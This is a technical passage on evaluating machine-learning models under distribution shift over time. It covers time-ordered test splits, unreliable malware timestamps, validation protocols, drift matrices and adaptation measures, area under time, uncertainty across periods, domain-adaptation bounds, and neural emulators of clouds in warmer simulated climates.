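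The realistic ratio is an estimate. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware ranging from 6% to 18.8%, and settled on 10%, with each month between 8% and 12%. Holding the ratio steady makes months comparable, but it also removes any real label shift from the test. Where researchers have the full stream of cases, a random sample from each month preserves that shift.

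The constraint applies only to the test set. Developers may choose any class ratio for training, as long as they don't use data from the test period to choose it.

### When the dates are missing or wrong

A time-ordered split needs timestamps, which many datasets lack. Rubachev and colleagues judged that 53 of 100 commonly used tabular datasets might drift because they were collected over time, but only 15 of those 53 had timestamps.

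Even recorded dates can be wrong. A Windows program contains a timestamp meant to record when its developer compiled it (turned the source code into a runnable file). *Trouble With Time* (Raff and Kapoor, 2026) compared this timestamp with the day someone first submitted the file to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, for about 2.9 million files from EMBER2024, a malware dataset collected over roughly a year. The timestamp preceded the first submission by a median of 204 days for harmless files and 3,157 days (more than eight years) for malware.

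Attackers falsify timestamps to hide when they were active or to make a file match the files around it, but ordinary software development also produces wrong timestamps. Some developers replace the timestamp with a fixed marker so that the same source code always produces an identical file. Others compile on a virtual machine whose clock resets each time it starts. Raff and Kapoor counted a timestamp as obviously bad if it was zero, clearly later than the first submission, before 1995, in 2030 or later, or shared by at least 1,000 files. By this rule, 24% of the harmless training files and 45% of the malicious ones had bad timestamps.

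Sorting such files by timestamp would break both of the first two constraints. Some test files would actually be older than some training files, and malware would tend to be dated years earlier than harmless files that appeared on the same day. First-submission dates are better but imperfect, since a file can exist for months or years before anyone submits it.

Not everyone has access to those dates, so Raff and Kapoor tried to recover them with machine learning. They trained decision trees on features of the files and a neural network on the raw bytes. When the models predicted the date directly, the average error on the main test set was between 149 and 203 days. Guessing the middle of the collection period for every file would give errors of similar size.

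A time-ordered split only requires the files to be in the right order, but the models failed at that too. The best rank correlation with the true order, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect order, was 0.22 on a small set of 605 later files. The raw timestamp reached 0.217 on the same set. On the main test set, the raw timestamp reached only 0.10, and every learned score did worse.

The date models themselves failed to transfer to a later period. Nearly all of the 539,869 test files were newer than any training file, but one model assigned fewer than a tenth of them a date after its training data ended.

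The models predicted whether a timestamp was within 30 days of the file's first submission with an AUROC of about 0.97. Researchers could use these predictions to keep only files with trustworthy dates. But only 22% of the test files had timestamps that close, and a detector's accuracy on those files may not hold for the rest.

### Choosing a model without using the test period

If developers train many versions of a model and pick one by its test score, that score is no longer a fair estimate. Roth found that choosing among ten model configurations this way raised the reported AUROC by 0.040 on average. For datasets of about 1,900 examples, Roth attributed roughly 90% of the gain to luck. Luck matters less in larger datasets, but in a time-ordered test of any size, the chosen version may be the one that happens to suit the test period.

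Developers therefore choose using a validation set, a third portion of the data. Neural networks depend on it heavily because developers usually also use the validation score to decide when to stop training. Rubachev and colleagues split the data in time order, with the oldest for training, newer data for validation and the newest for the test. Validation then resembles deployment, because the model has to predict data from after its training period.

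The disadvantage is that the model never learns from the newest data before the cutoff. Cai and Ye (2025) measured the effect of this in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*. They kept the final test in the future, as in TabReD, and changed only how they divided the earlier data into training and validation sets. Splitting it at random improved test scores by an average of 2.17% across 11 methods. Random validation therefore selected better models, even though it gives a poor estimate of how well a model will do in future.

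To find out why, they ran controlled comparisons with three neural methods:

| Change | Held fixed | Average effect on test score |
|---|---|---|
| Train on newer data | Validation and test sets | +1.62% |
| Move the validation set further from the training data, so that the shift is more like the one at test time | Training and test sets | +0.59% |
| Validate on data from before the training period instead of after it | Training lag and distance to the validation set | −0.91% |

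Reducing the lag between the training data and the test had the largest effect. It was 2.19% for ModernNCA, which predicts by looking up similar training examples and so benefits directly from recent ones. Validating on older data lowered performance by 0.91%, less than the 1.62% gained from newer training data.

Cai and Ye combined these results in an improved protocol. The model trains on data right up to the cutoff, and the validation set comes from the older end of the data. The time gap between the validation and training sets is similar to the gap between the training and test sets. The average gain over TabReD's split was 2.18%, about the same as with random validation.

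The standard deviation of the scores was 154% higher on average with random validation than with TabReD's time-ordered split, and 17% higher with the new protocol. A few methods account for most of the 154%. The increase was 616% for LightGBM and 456% for XGBoost, both decision-tree methods. For some neural networks, random validation was about as stable as TabReD's split, and the increase for a plain network was under 2%.

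The new protocol assumes that the data shift at a fairly even rate, so predicting backwards is about as hard as predicting forwards. Cai and Ye found that the result depended strongly on the dataset, mainly because some datasets have many more examples from some dates than others. An abrupt change would also be a problem. If a hospital had switched coding systems two years ago, validation on records from before the switch would favour settings that suit the old codes.

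A team can also choose its settings on a time-ordered validation set and then retrain on all the data up to the cutoff. This adds the newest examples to the training data but leaves no validation data to show when to stop, so the team has to fix the length of training in advance.

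## Did the model age, or did the task get harder?

A time-ordered split gives a fair estimate of a model's accuracy on later data, but it doesn't explain a low score. If a model scores 90% on held-out data from its own period and 60% on data from two periods later, the patterns it learned may no longer hold, in which case retraining would help. Or the later cases may be harder to classify, in which case a retrained model would do little better.

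### The drift matrix

To tell these apart, researchers train one model on each period and test every model on every period. The results form a drift matrix, in which the cell A(t, τ) is the accuracy of the model trained on period t and tested on period τ. Here is an invented one, in percent:

| | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on period 1 | 90 | 78 | 60 |
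| Trained on period 2 | 87 | 81 | 63 |
| Trained on period 3 | 82 | 79 | 66 |

Each row shows one model's accuracy over time. The top row (90, 78, 60) is what a team would see if it deployed the first model and tracked its accuracy. This row mixes the effects of ageing and difficulty, because the test cases change as the model gets older.

The diagonal (90, 81, 66) shows how well a fresh model does in each period. These models are all equally new, so a fall along the diagonal means the task became harder for this kind of model.

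Each column compares models on the same test cases. In the last column (60, 63, 66), accuracy rises as the training data get closer to period 3. The diagonal cell in each column gives the accuracy of the reference model, which was trained on the target period itself.

The cells below the diagonal test models on data older than their training data. Few teams need such predictions, but they help check whether the task got harder. The period-3 model scores 82% on period 1 and 66% on period 3, so period 1 is easier.

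Agarwal and Nenkova published a matrix of this kind for finding the names of people, places and organisations in tweets. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on 2,000 tweets from a single year and tested it on later years. The scores are F1 times 100:

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2014 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| Trained on 2015 | | 72.0 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
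| Trained on 2016 | | | 70.3 | 69.3 | 78.9 |
| Trained on 2017 | | | | 68.6 | 78.3 |
| Trained on 2018 | | | | | 80.0 |

The 2014 model scored ten points higher on tweets from 2019 than on tweets from 2015. Every model scored about ten points higher on the 2019 tweets than on tweets from 2018, so the 2019 tweets must have been easier. It is unclear why. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and tweets from 2018 were longer and contained more names, but scores didn't jump until the 2019 tweets. On those tweets, the 2014 model scored 2.2 points lower than the 2018 model, a small disadvantage that can't be seen from the 2014 model's scores alone.

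A row can also make an outdated model look stable. With GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, the 2014 model lost only 1.1 points between 2015 and 2019, but in 2019 it scored 8.9 points lower than a model trained on 2018 tweets.

### Splitting the loss

With a reference model, we can divide the loss in the invented example into two parts. We subtract A(3,3) and add it back:

$$A(1,1) - A(1,3) = \underbrace{[A(1,1) - A(3,3)]}_{\text{task difficulty}} + \underbrace{[A(3,3) - A(1,3)]}_{\text{failed transfer}}$$

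$$90 - 60 = (90 - 66) + (66 - 60) = 24 + 6$$

Of the 30 points lost, 24 come from a harder task. Retraining on period 3 would recover only the other 6.

Either part can be negative. In the loan example, a model's accuracy fell from 88% to 82% when self-employed applicants began to repay more often, while a new model would have scored 90%. The task had become easier, so difficulty accounts for −2 points of the 6-point drop and failed transfer accounts for 8.

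Other researchers divide the loss by its cause. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the standard division into a covariate-shift part and an outcome-shift part. Write $L(i, r)$ for the model's average loss on the inputs of period i when the labels follow the rule of period r. Between periods 1 and 2, the loss then changes by:

$$L(2,2) - L(1,1) = \underbrace{[L(2,1) - L(1,1)]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{[L(2,2) - L(2,1)]}_{\text{outcome shift}}$$

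This division shows what changed, but not whether retraining would help. Suppose the share of self-employed borrowers who repay rises from 40% to 50%. The old model predicts that they default, so its accuracy on this group falls from 60% to 50%. All of that loss is outcome shift, but a new model would do no better, because repayment in this group is now as likely as default.

Covariate shift can cause a loss that retraining would repair, for instance if a new type of applicant appears who was absent from the old model's training data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) divides the loss into three terms, one for familiar but hard examples that have become more common, one for changes in how inputs relate to outcomes, and one for examples that were rare or absent in training. The new applicants fall under the third term.

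### Measures based on the reference model

In *Tracking Adaptation Time*, Iovine and colleagues propose measures for separating slow adaptation from harder data. They start from the temporal transfer ratio, the share of the reference model's accuracy that the old model reaches:

$$g(t, \tau) = \frac{A(t, \tau)}{A(\tau, \tau)}$$

In the invented matrix, g(1,3) is 60/66, or 0.91. If the old model beats the reference model, they clip the ratio to 1.

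The temporal adaptation score compares averages over the next n periods:

$$TAS_t = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A(t, t+k)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A(t+k, t+k)}$$

For the period-1 model this is (78 + 60)/(81 + 66), or 0.94.

The stability horizon is meant to show how long a model stays acceptable. It is the largest number of periods h after which the ratio is at least some threshold δ:

$$SH_\delta(t) = \max\{h \ge 0 : g(t, t+h) \ge \delta\}$$

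The drift horizon is meant to show when a change in accuracy becomes significant. It uses a running total, which grows each period by the difference between the model's current accuracy and its in-period accuracy, minus a tolerance ε. The horizon is the first period in which the total exceeds a limit λ:

$$S_0 = 0, \qquad S_h = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{h-1} + |A(t, t+h) - A(t,t)| - \varepsilon\bigr)$$

$$DH_t = \min\{h : S_h > \lambda\}$$

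Iovine and colleagues computed all of these for FMoW-Time, the satellite images from the Wild-Time benchmark. They set δ to 0.6 and λ to 0.15 and followed each of ten yearly models for six years. The table gives averages:

| Method | In-period accuracy | Forward accuracy | Adaptation score | Stability horizon | Drift horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 32.8% | 21.3% | 63.4% | 2.9 years | 6.1 years |
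| Synaptic Intelligence | 30.8% | 26.8% | 80.1% | 4.8 years | 6.0 years |
| CORAL | 30.9% | 24.8% | 74.2% | 4.9 years | 6.5 years |
| Ordinary training | 31.9% | 25.7% | 74.6% | 4.5 years | 6.7 years |
| A-GEM | 16.2% | 6.9% | 42.9% | 1.7 years | 6.3 years |
| Fine-tuning | 32.5% | 27.1% | 75.9% | 5.1 years | 6.4 years |

Fine-tuning here means updating one model year by year. Synaptic Intelligence and A-GEM also update a model in sequence, with safeguards against forgetting older data. MoCo learns image features by comparing unlabeled images, and a streaming classifier then uses those features.

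MoCo had the highest in-period accuracy, but its adaptation score shows that it kept only 63% of what its own reference models achieved.

On the yearbook photos, the average adaptation scores of seven methods were between 96.2% and 97.8%. Iovine and colleagues highlight the MoCo model trained around 1970, whose accuracy fell from about 99% on photos from its own period to about 77% on later ones, while its adaptation score stayed close to 90%. They conclude that most of the drop came from harder data.

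The reported numbers support a weaker version of that conclusion. If 77% is nine-tenths of the reference accuracy, the reference models averaged about 86%. Roughly 13 of the 22 points lost are then due to difficulty and 9 to failed transfer, which is a lot for retraining to recover on a two-class task.

In a two-dimensional map of image features, the two classes of photo also overlap more with each decade. This is only indirect evidence that the task got harder, since photos that overlap in one set of features may still be easy to separate with another.

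### Where the measures mislead

Anyone can get half the answers right on a balanced two-class task by guessing, so a ratio of raw accuracies flatters a weak model. If c is the accuracy of guessing, the share of above-chance accuracy that the old model keeps is:

$$\frac{A(t, \tau) - c}{A(\tau, \tau) - c}$$

If the invented matrix comes from a balanced two-class task, chance accuracy is 50%, and subtracting it lowers the ratio for period 3 from 60/66 = 0.91 to 10/16 = 0.63. The 1970 model kept about 76% of the above-chance accuracy, not 90%.

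Correcting for chance matters most for the worst models. A-GEM's lowest yearbook accuracy was 56.5% and its lowest adaptation score was 61.0%. If both come from the same training year, the model kept only about 15% of the above-chance accuracy. The correction makes little difference for the satellite images, because with so many categories a guess is rarely right.

If 90% of loans are repaid, always predicting "repay" is right 90% of the time, so c should be 0.9. This value changes with the repayment rate. The corrected ratio becomes unstable when the reference model is barely better than guessing.

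**Clipping hides cases where older data are better.** In the tweet matrix, the 2016 model beat the 2017 model on tweets from 2018, 69.3 to 68.6. That gap may be chance, but clipping would hide a large one too. Clipping also biases averages downward. If an old model is as good as the reference model, and the measured ratio is 0.97 half the time and 1.03 the other half, the clipped average is 0.985, which looks like a slight loss.

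The stability horizon is the last period in which the ratio reaches the threshold, even if the ratio fell below it earlier. With a threshold of 0.6, a model with ratios of 0.95, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.65 over four years has a stability horizon of four years, although it was below the threshold in years two and three. A team that wants to know when to replace a model is better off counting the periods before the first failure, which here gives one year.

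The threshold of 0.6 is also lenient, because it accepts a model that gets 40% fewer answers right than the reference model. Iovine and colleagues mention 0.9 as a possible setting.

The drift horizon counts improvement as drift because its formula uses the absolute difference in accuracy. With a tolerance of zero and the limit of 0.15, a model that improves from 60% to 68% and stays there would show "significant" drift in its second year. The formula also compares the model with its own past rather than with a reference model, so it can't separate ageing from difficulty, as the other measures were meant to do.

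The word "significant" has no statistical meaning here either, because the researchers chose λ by judgement. They could instead simulate test sets of the same size without any shift, and choose λ and ε so that, say, 5% of the simulations produce a false alarm. The results suggest that their setting was insensitive. MoCo lost 11.5 points on average, more than a third of its accuracy, and still had an average drift horizon of 6.1 years. Unless ε is large, a gap of that size takes the running total past 0.15 by the second year.

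**Many of the horizons are not durations at all.** These are the values for fine-tuning, one for each training year:

- Stability horizon: 4, 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6
- Drift horizon: 2, 7, 7, 7, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7

The test window was six years long, and a 7 means that the model did not cross the limit in that time. Eight of the ten drift horizons are therefore censored, meaning that their true values exceed six years by an unknown amount. The average of 6.4 years counts each of them as exactly seven. With a ten-year window and a placeholder of 11, the same method could have given a much higher average for the same models.

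Iovine and colleagues note that these values are cut off at the edge of the window. But they also interpret the similar drift horizons of most methods as a shared limit of about six years, after which adaptation stops working. The length of the window explains that similarity at least as well.

Four of the stability horizons are also at the edge. The median is more useful than the average here because it stays at five years however long those four models would have lasted. For the drift horizon, we can only say that the median is more than six years.

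### How good is the reference model?

The split between difficulty and failed transfer depends on the reference model, and an undertrained one makes the old model look better than it is. Suppose period 3 had few labelled cases, and with more of them the reference model would have scored 76% instead of 66%. Difficulty would then account for 14 of the 30 points and failed transfer for 16. The old model's transfer ratio would fall from 0.91 to 0.79, even though the old model itself had not changed.

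On FMoW-Time, for example, fine-tuning beat Synaptic Intelligence on both in-period and forward accuracy but had a lower adaptation score (75.9% against 80.1%). Each method is scored against its own reference models. Dividing forward accuracy by the score suggests that the reference models' accuracy averaged about 36% for fine-tuning and 33% for Synaptic Intelligence. If both methods were scored against fine-tuning's reference models, Synaptic Intelligence would score about 75%, slightly below fine-tuning.

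All of these reference models may have had too little training data. With ordinary training on one year of images at a time, in-period accuracy averaged 31.9%. In the original Wild-Time test, a network trained on all the images from 2002 to 2012 reached 58% on held-out images from those years. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough. Retraining the reference model on half its data is a more direct check. If accuracy drops noticeably, the original model would probably have done better with more data, and the measured difficulty is too high.

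The reference model's score, A(τ, τ), can also be inflated. If the reference model's test set contains near-duplicates of its training examples, the old model appears to have aged more than it has. Tuning can have a similar effect. Agarwal and Nenkova found that choosing model settings on data from the test year can exaggerate the benefit of newer training data.

One solution is to use the same reference for every model. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained language models on web text in monthly steps from May 2013 to July 2024. They built a matrix from log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, and subtracted from each column the result of one model trained on all the months together:

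$$R_{i,j} = E_{i,j} - E^*_j$$

Here $E_{i,j}$ is the log-perplexity of the model updated through month i on text from month j, and $E^*_j$ is the log-perplexity of the common reference model on the same text. The difference is called regret. Subtracting $E^*_j$ removes differences in difficulty between months, and a weak model on the diagonal can't distort the rest of its column.

Li and colleagues also don't clip regret at zero, so it can be negative. One series of models, updated each month on new text only, had an average regret of −0.011 on the month it had just learned, where it beat the reference model, and 0.145 on later months. But this regret doesn't measure the loss a team could have avoided by retraining in month j, because the common reference model also learned from later months.

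Many studies use cumulative training, training each model on all the data up to its cutoff, as Holzinger and Colletti do when comparing architectures. The newer models then have more data as well as newer data. If an old model trained on 10,000 loans scores 60% and a new one trained on 30,000 loans scores 66%, the gap could come from the larger training set or from the newer data.

Agarwal and Nenkova avoided the problem by training on one period at a time and cutting every period's data down to the size of the smallest. A lender with cumulative data could instead train a third model on a random 10,000 of the 30,000 loans. If that model scores 63%, half the gap comes from the amount of data and half from its recency. The full six points still matter when deciding whether to retrain, because the lender would get both benefits.

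Training the reference model on cumulative data can also weaken it. If the labelling rule has changed, two-thirds of those 30,000 loans might be labelled under the old rule, and a model trained only on the newest 10,000 could do better.

### Area under time

Reducing a drift matrix to one number can again confuse an ageing model with a harder task. A common summary subtracts the average forward accuracy from the average diagonal accuracy. In the invented matrix, the diagonal averages 79% and the three forward cells (78, 60 and 63) average 67%, which gives a "decay" of 12 points. But if both old models had matched the reference models, the forward cells would have been 81, 66 and 66, and the decay would still have been 8 points. This is because later periods, which are harder in this example, appear more often among the forward cells and so count for more in their average.

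In malware research, the usual summary is the area under time, or AUT, which Pendlebury and colleagues introduced. It condenses one row of the matrix. If $P_k$ is a detector's score in month k, usually F1, and there are N months of testing, then:

$$AUT = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} \frac{P_k + P_{k+1}}{2}$$

Suppose a detector's F1 is 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.20 over four months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.45, so the area is 2.05/3, or 0.68. A detector that scores 0.68 every month has the same area, but a company that relied on the first detector would be nearly unprotected in month four. The drop in month four has little effect on the area, partly because the formula gives the first and last months half the weight of the others. If all four months had equal weight, the average would be 0.65.

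The extended version of *TESSERACT* illustrates this with real detectors trained on Android apps from 2014. Over the next 48 months, a linear detector had an area of 0.50 and a neural network 0.49. Computed over three months at a time, the linear detector's area ranged from 0.75 down to 0.14. The neural network was ahead over the first two years (0.64 versus 0.61) and behind over the last two (0.36 versus 0.39). The original, shorter study had found the neural network more robust, but the longer test did not.

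Every month also counts equally, however few apps it contains. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) found that December 2016 had only 75 apps in the same dataset. Leaving that month out raised one detector's area from 0.46 to 0.49.

McFadden and colleagues still use the area as their main measure, and it is a reasonable way to rank detectors tested on the same months. It can't be used to explain a low score, because it involves no reference model. Reporting the worst month as well would reveal a collapse, but the lowest of 48 noisy scores will usually be below the detector's true worst level, especially if some months have few apps. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) leaves out worst-time performance because other measures took priority.

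### Few periods, much uncertainty

The result also depends on which year a study happens to start from. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck". They trained each detector on one year of apps and computed the area under time for the next:

| Detector | Trained 2014, tested 2015 | Trained 2015, tested 2016 | Trained 2016, tested 2017 | Trained 2017, tested 2018 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
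| DREBIN (linear) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin (neural network) | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| MalScan (decision trees) | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 |

A study that used only the last split would have ranked MalScan first, although it came last in the other three. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over all the splits, and conclude that DREBIN does slightly better than DeepDrebin on average. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because most of DREBIN's average lead comes from a single year. Its leads in the four splits were 0.02, 0.01, 0.08 and −0.02.

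Researchers often report uncertainty by training the same network several times with different random seeds, which change its initial weights and the order of the training examples. The spread in the scores measures how much they depend on chance in training. But all the runs use the same training and test periods, so adding seeds can't show how the network would have scored in other years, or that the 2019 tweets were unusually easy.

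The results for RoBERTa depend heavily on 2019. Agarwal and Nenkova compared each model's score in its first test year with its scores in later years. RoBERTa gained an average of 3.2 points across the ten possible comparisons, and the average was positive in each of three sets of seeds. Without the four comparisons that involve 2019, however, RoBERTa lost an average of 0.5 points. Agarwal and Nenkova tested the ten differences for significance and correctly did not find the gain significant.

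Their test wrongly treats the ten differences as independent. To measure the benefit of newer training data, they compared each newer model with the same 2014 model. All ten differences favour the newer model, which would be strong evidence if they were independent. But if the 2014 tweets happened to be poor training data, all ten would tend to favour the newer model.

Resampling whole periods gives a better idea of the uncertainty. Suppose an old model trails the reference model by 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 points in five test periods, an average of 4. The procedure is:

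1. Draw five periods at random from the five, with replacement, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Average the gaps for the periods drawn. All the test cases from a period stay together, because they share whatever was unusual about it.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Here the range is 1.6 to 8.0 points. New seeds might move the average by only half a point, and an interval based on them would miss most of the uncertainty, which comes from the one period with a gap of 12. (The same logic applies to tests of whether an old model is worse than a new one, which compare the two on the same cases.)

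With only five periods, even this interval is probably too narrow. Neighbouring periods also tend to resemble each other, and drawing them one at a time ignores that. The usual remedy is to draw runs of consecutive periods, such as two or three years, but a dataset needs decades of records to supply more than a few separate runs.

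## Under what conditions does an old model keep working?

A drift matrix shows how much accuracy a model has lost, but only once labels from the new period arrive. Before deployment, a team would rather have a guarantee that the loss will stay small. Mathematicians have proved several, called bounds. They are usually too weak to rely on, but their terms show what has to stay the same for an old model to keep working.

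### Bounds on the loss

The simplest bound uses the total variation distance between two periods, which is half the sum of all the changes in probability:

$$TV(P_t, P_u) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{x,y} |P_u(x,y) - P_t(x,y)|$$

The distance is 0 for identical periods and 1 for periods that have no cases in common. If the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1, a fixed model's expected loss changes by at most this distance:

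$$|L_u(h) - L_t(h)| = \Bigl|\sum_{x,y} \ell(h(x), y)\,[P_u(x,y) - P_t(x,y)]\Bigr| \le TV(P_t, P_u)$$

The loss rises by the full distance only if the model is wrong on every case that became more common and right on every case that became rarer. Take the loan example, in which the self-employed share of applicants rose from 20% to 50%:

| Applicant and outcome | Training period | Later period | Change in points |
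|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, repays | 76% | 47.5% | −28.5 |
| Salaried, defaults | 4% | 2.5% | −1.5 |
| Self-employed, repays | 8% | 20% | +12 |
| Self-employed, defaults | 12% | 30% | +18 |

The increases add up to 30 points, so the distance is 0.30 and accuracy can't fall below 88 − 30 = 58%. It fell only to 77.5%, because part of the increase was in self-employed defaults, which the model predicts correctly.

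To estimate this distance, a team needs labelled cases from the new period, and with those it could simply measure the model's accuracy. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues published a bound that separates what unlabelled inputs can reveal from what they can't. *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023) gives it in this form, though with a different letter for the last term:

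$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S, T) + \lambda$$

Here S (the "source") is the training period, T (the "target") is the period of use, and ε is the error rate. $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models that training could have produced. The share of inputs on which two of these models disagree can differ between the periods, and half the divergence d is the largest such difference for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates over the two periods that any single model in the set can reach.

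The proof compares the old model h with h*, the model whose errors in the two periods sum to λ. In the new period, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the new period is at most their rate in the training period plus half the divergence. In the training period, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The old model's error in the new period is therefore at most its error in the training period, plus half the divergence, plus λ. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) attributes the λ term to the same steps.

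In the loan example, $\mathcal{H}$ contains just four rules, since a rule can predict "repay" or "default" for each of the two groups. These are the terms for two of the later periods, in percentage points:

| | More self-employed applicants | Self-employed repay more often |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the training period | 12 | 12 |
| Half the divergence | 30 | 0 |
| λ | 34.5 | 26 |
| Ben-David bound on the new error | 76.5 | 38 |
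| Total variation bound on the new error | 42 | 18 |
| Actual new error | 22.5 | 18 |

When more applicants are self-employed, the old model is still the best possible one, but the Ben-David bound allows an error of 76.5%, which is worse than guessing. λ is large because it includes the errors in both periods that no model can avoid. When the self-employed repay more often, the total variation bound is exact, because the old model is right on the only case that became rarer and wrong on the only case that became more common.

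### Why the bounds rarely certify a model

The bounds get weaker as the inputs get richer. No detector can tell old inputs from new ones with an AUROC above $1 - (1 - TV)^2/2$, where $TV$ is the total variation distance between the two input distributions. On the four tabular datasets in *When to Trust a PFN*, detectors reached an AUROC of at least 0.9, so $TV$ was at least 0.55. The first bound would then allow a loss of at least 55 points, more than ten times the actual losses.

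The divergence in the Ben-David bound has the same problem. It depends on the worst pair of models in $\mathcal{H}$, and a class of flexible neural networks nearly always contains a pair that disagrees mostly on the new inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the bound is loose whenever a classifier can easily separate the old inputs from the new ones.

Unlabelled data also can't reveal λ. In the second column of the table, the applicants look exactly as they did before, so the divergence is zero. A lender without new labels can't tell whether 40% or 70% of the self-employed now repay, and the best prediction for them differs between the two cases. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general argument that two problems can produce identical training data and still need different predictions later, so no method that uses only the training data can guarantee a low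 error on both.

*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) says that estimating this last term, λ, usually requires some labelled data from the target. Other bounds replace λ with the error that one period's labelling rule would make in the other period, but measuring that error also requires new labels. In practice, people who use these bounds assume that λ is small, meaning that one model can work well in both periods.

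### Three conditions that help

One favourable condition is that P(y|x) stays the same and the new inputs lie where the model was well fitted. If no input has become more than B times as common as it was, the error can't grow by more than a factor of B:

$$L_u(h) = \sum_x \frac{P_u(x)}{P_t(x)}\,P_t(x)\,L(h \mid x) \le B\,L_t(h)$$

L(h|x) is the model's average loss on input x, which doesn't change if P(y|x) is stable. In the first loan case, self-employed applicants became 2.5 times as common, so the error is at most 2.5 × 12% = 30%. This bound is much closer to the true 22.5% than the others, but it assumes P(y|x) is stable, which the lender can't check without labels.

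The guarantee no longer holds when a new kind of input appears. If the lender starts receiving applications from students and the training data contained none, B is infinite. The network will still produce predictions for these applications, but its training does not ensure that they are accurate.

An old model also keeps working if the change affects only features it ignores. Its loss stays exactly the same, provided the features it uses keep the same relation to the label. But it is hard to know which features a model uses. Suppose in the training period all salaried applicants apply at a branch and all self-employed ones apply online. One model predicts "default" for the self-employed, and another predicts "default" for everyone who applies online. Both are 88% accurate, and held-out data from that period cannot distinguish them.

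Now suppose half of the salaried applicants start applying online and repay as reliably as before. The first model's accuracy stays at 88%. The second model now wrongly predicts that these applicants will default, and its accuracy falls to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 52%.

The third condition is that only the class frequencies have moved. A team can correct for this without retraining if the model gives good probabilities. It multiplies the probability of each class by the ratio of that class's new frequency to its old one, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

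$$P_u(y \mid x) \propto P_t(y \mid x)\,\frac{P_u(y)}{P_t(y)}$$

In the missed-bill example, where the default rate rises from 10% to 30%, the formula multiplies the old 25% probability of default by 0.3/0.1 to get 0.75, and the old 75% probability of repayment by 0.7/0.9 to get 0.583. Dividing 0.75 by the sum of the two gives the correct new default risk of 56%.

The lender can estimate the new default rate without new labels. Missed bills appear for 60% of defaulters and 20% of repayers. If 32% of new applicants have one, the default rate π satisfies 0.6π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.32, which gives π = 30%.

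This fails if P(x|y) has changed too. Suppose the recession also makes 40% of repayers miss a bill. Then 46% of applicants have a missed bill, and the same equation gives a default rate of 65% instead of the true 30%. A lender that knew the true rate would still calculate a 56% risk for borrowers with a missed bill, although only 39% of them now default.

### Warmer climates

Researchers usually have to wait for later data to find out which of these conditions held. In climate modelling, they can instead simulate a warmer future and test a neural network on it.

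A climate model divides the atmosphere into grid cells, typically 50 to 100 km wide. Clouds are much smaller, so the model uses a formula to estimate how they heat and dry the air in each cell. More detailed simulations can calculate this directly, but they are too slow to simulate a century. Several groups have therefore trained machine-learning models to imitate the slow calculation.

O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, trained a random forest, an average of decision trees, to copy a conventional formula for convection (the rise of warm, moist air). The forest predicted heating and moistening rates at 21 heights from the temperature, humidity and surface pressure. This was a clean test of transfer because the same formula produced the correct answers in every climate, so the rule linking inputs to outputs never changed.

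The forest explained 82% of the variance in these heating rates in the climate it was trained on. O'Gorman and Dwyer then tested it in a climate 6.5°C warmer, where it had no skill at predicting them within about 25 degrees of the equator. When they ran the whole climate model with the forest inside it, the predicted changes in tropical rainfall were wrong and far too large.

The physical rule held in both climates, but the random forest had fitted it only to training data that contained nothing as hot as the tropics of the warmer climate. O'Gorman and Dwyer estimated where the forest would fail by finding the latitude at which the warm climate's average temperature equals the highest average in the original climate. This was 19 degrees latitude at the surface and 24 degrees higher up, close to the observed limit.

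A random forest averages over training examples, so it can't predict a value outside their range. A neural network can, but one trained on a single climate still did poorly in a warmer one. In *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*, Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine (2018) trained a nine-layer network on about 140 million examples from one year of a simulated planet covered entirely by water. The network replaced the detailed cloud calculation and kept the climate stable and realistic for years of simulated time. When the researchers raised the sea temperature everywhere by 4°C, the tropical rain belt blurred and the network produced unrealistic heating patterns.

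The network did work under a smaller, local change. When Rasp and colleagues warmed the sea on one side of the planet and cooled it on the other by up to 3°C, average temperatures in the lower atmosphere stayed within 1°C of the correct values. So a network can work slightly beyond its training range, but it isn't clear in advance how far.

Both teams also tested models trained on the warm climate in the cooler one. O'Gorman and Dwyer's forest did well almost everywhere, because the middle latitudes of a warm planet resemble the tropics of a cooler one. To check this explanation, they trained another forest using only the warm planet's data from beyond 25 degrees of latitude. It predicted the cooler planet's tropics well but failed in the warm planet's tropics. Rasp and colleagues' network was realistic at the cooler planet's equator but failed at the poles, which were colder than anything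 in its training data.

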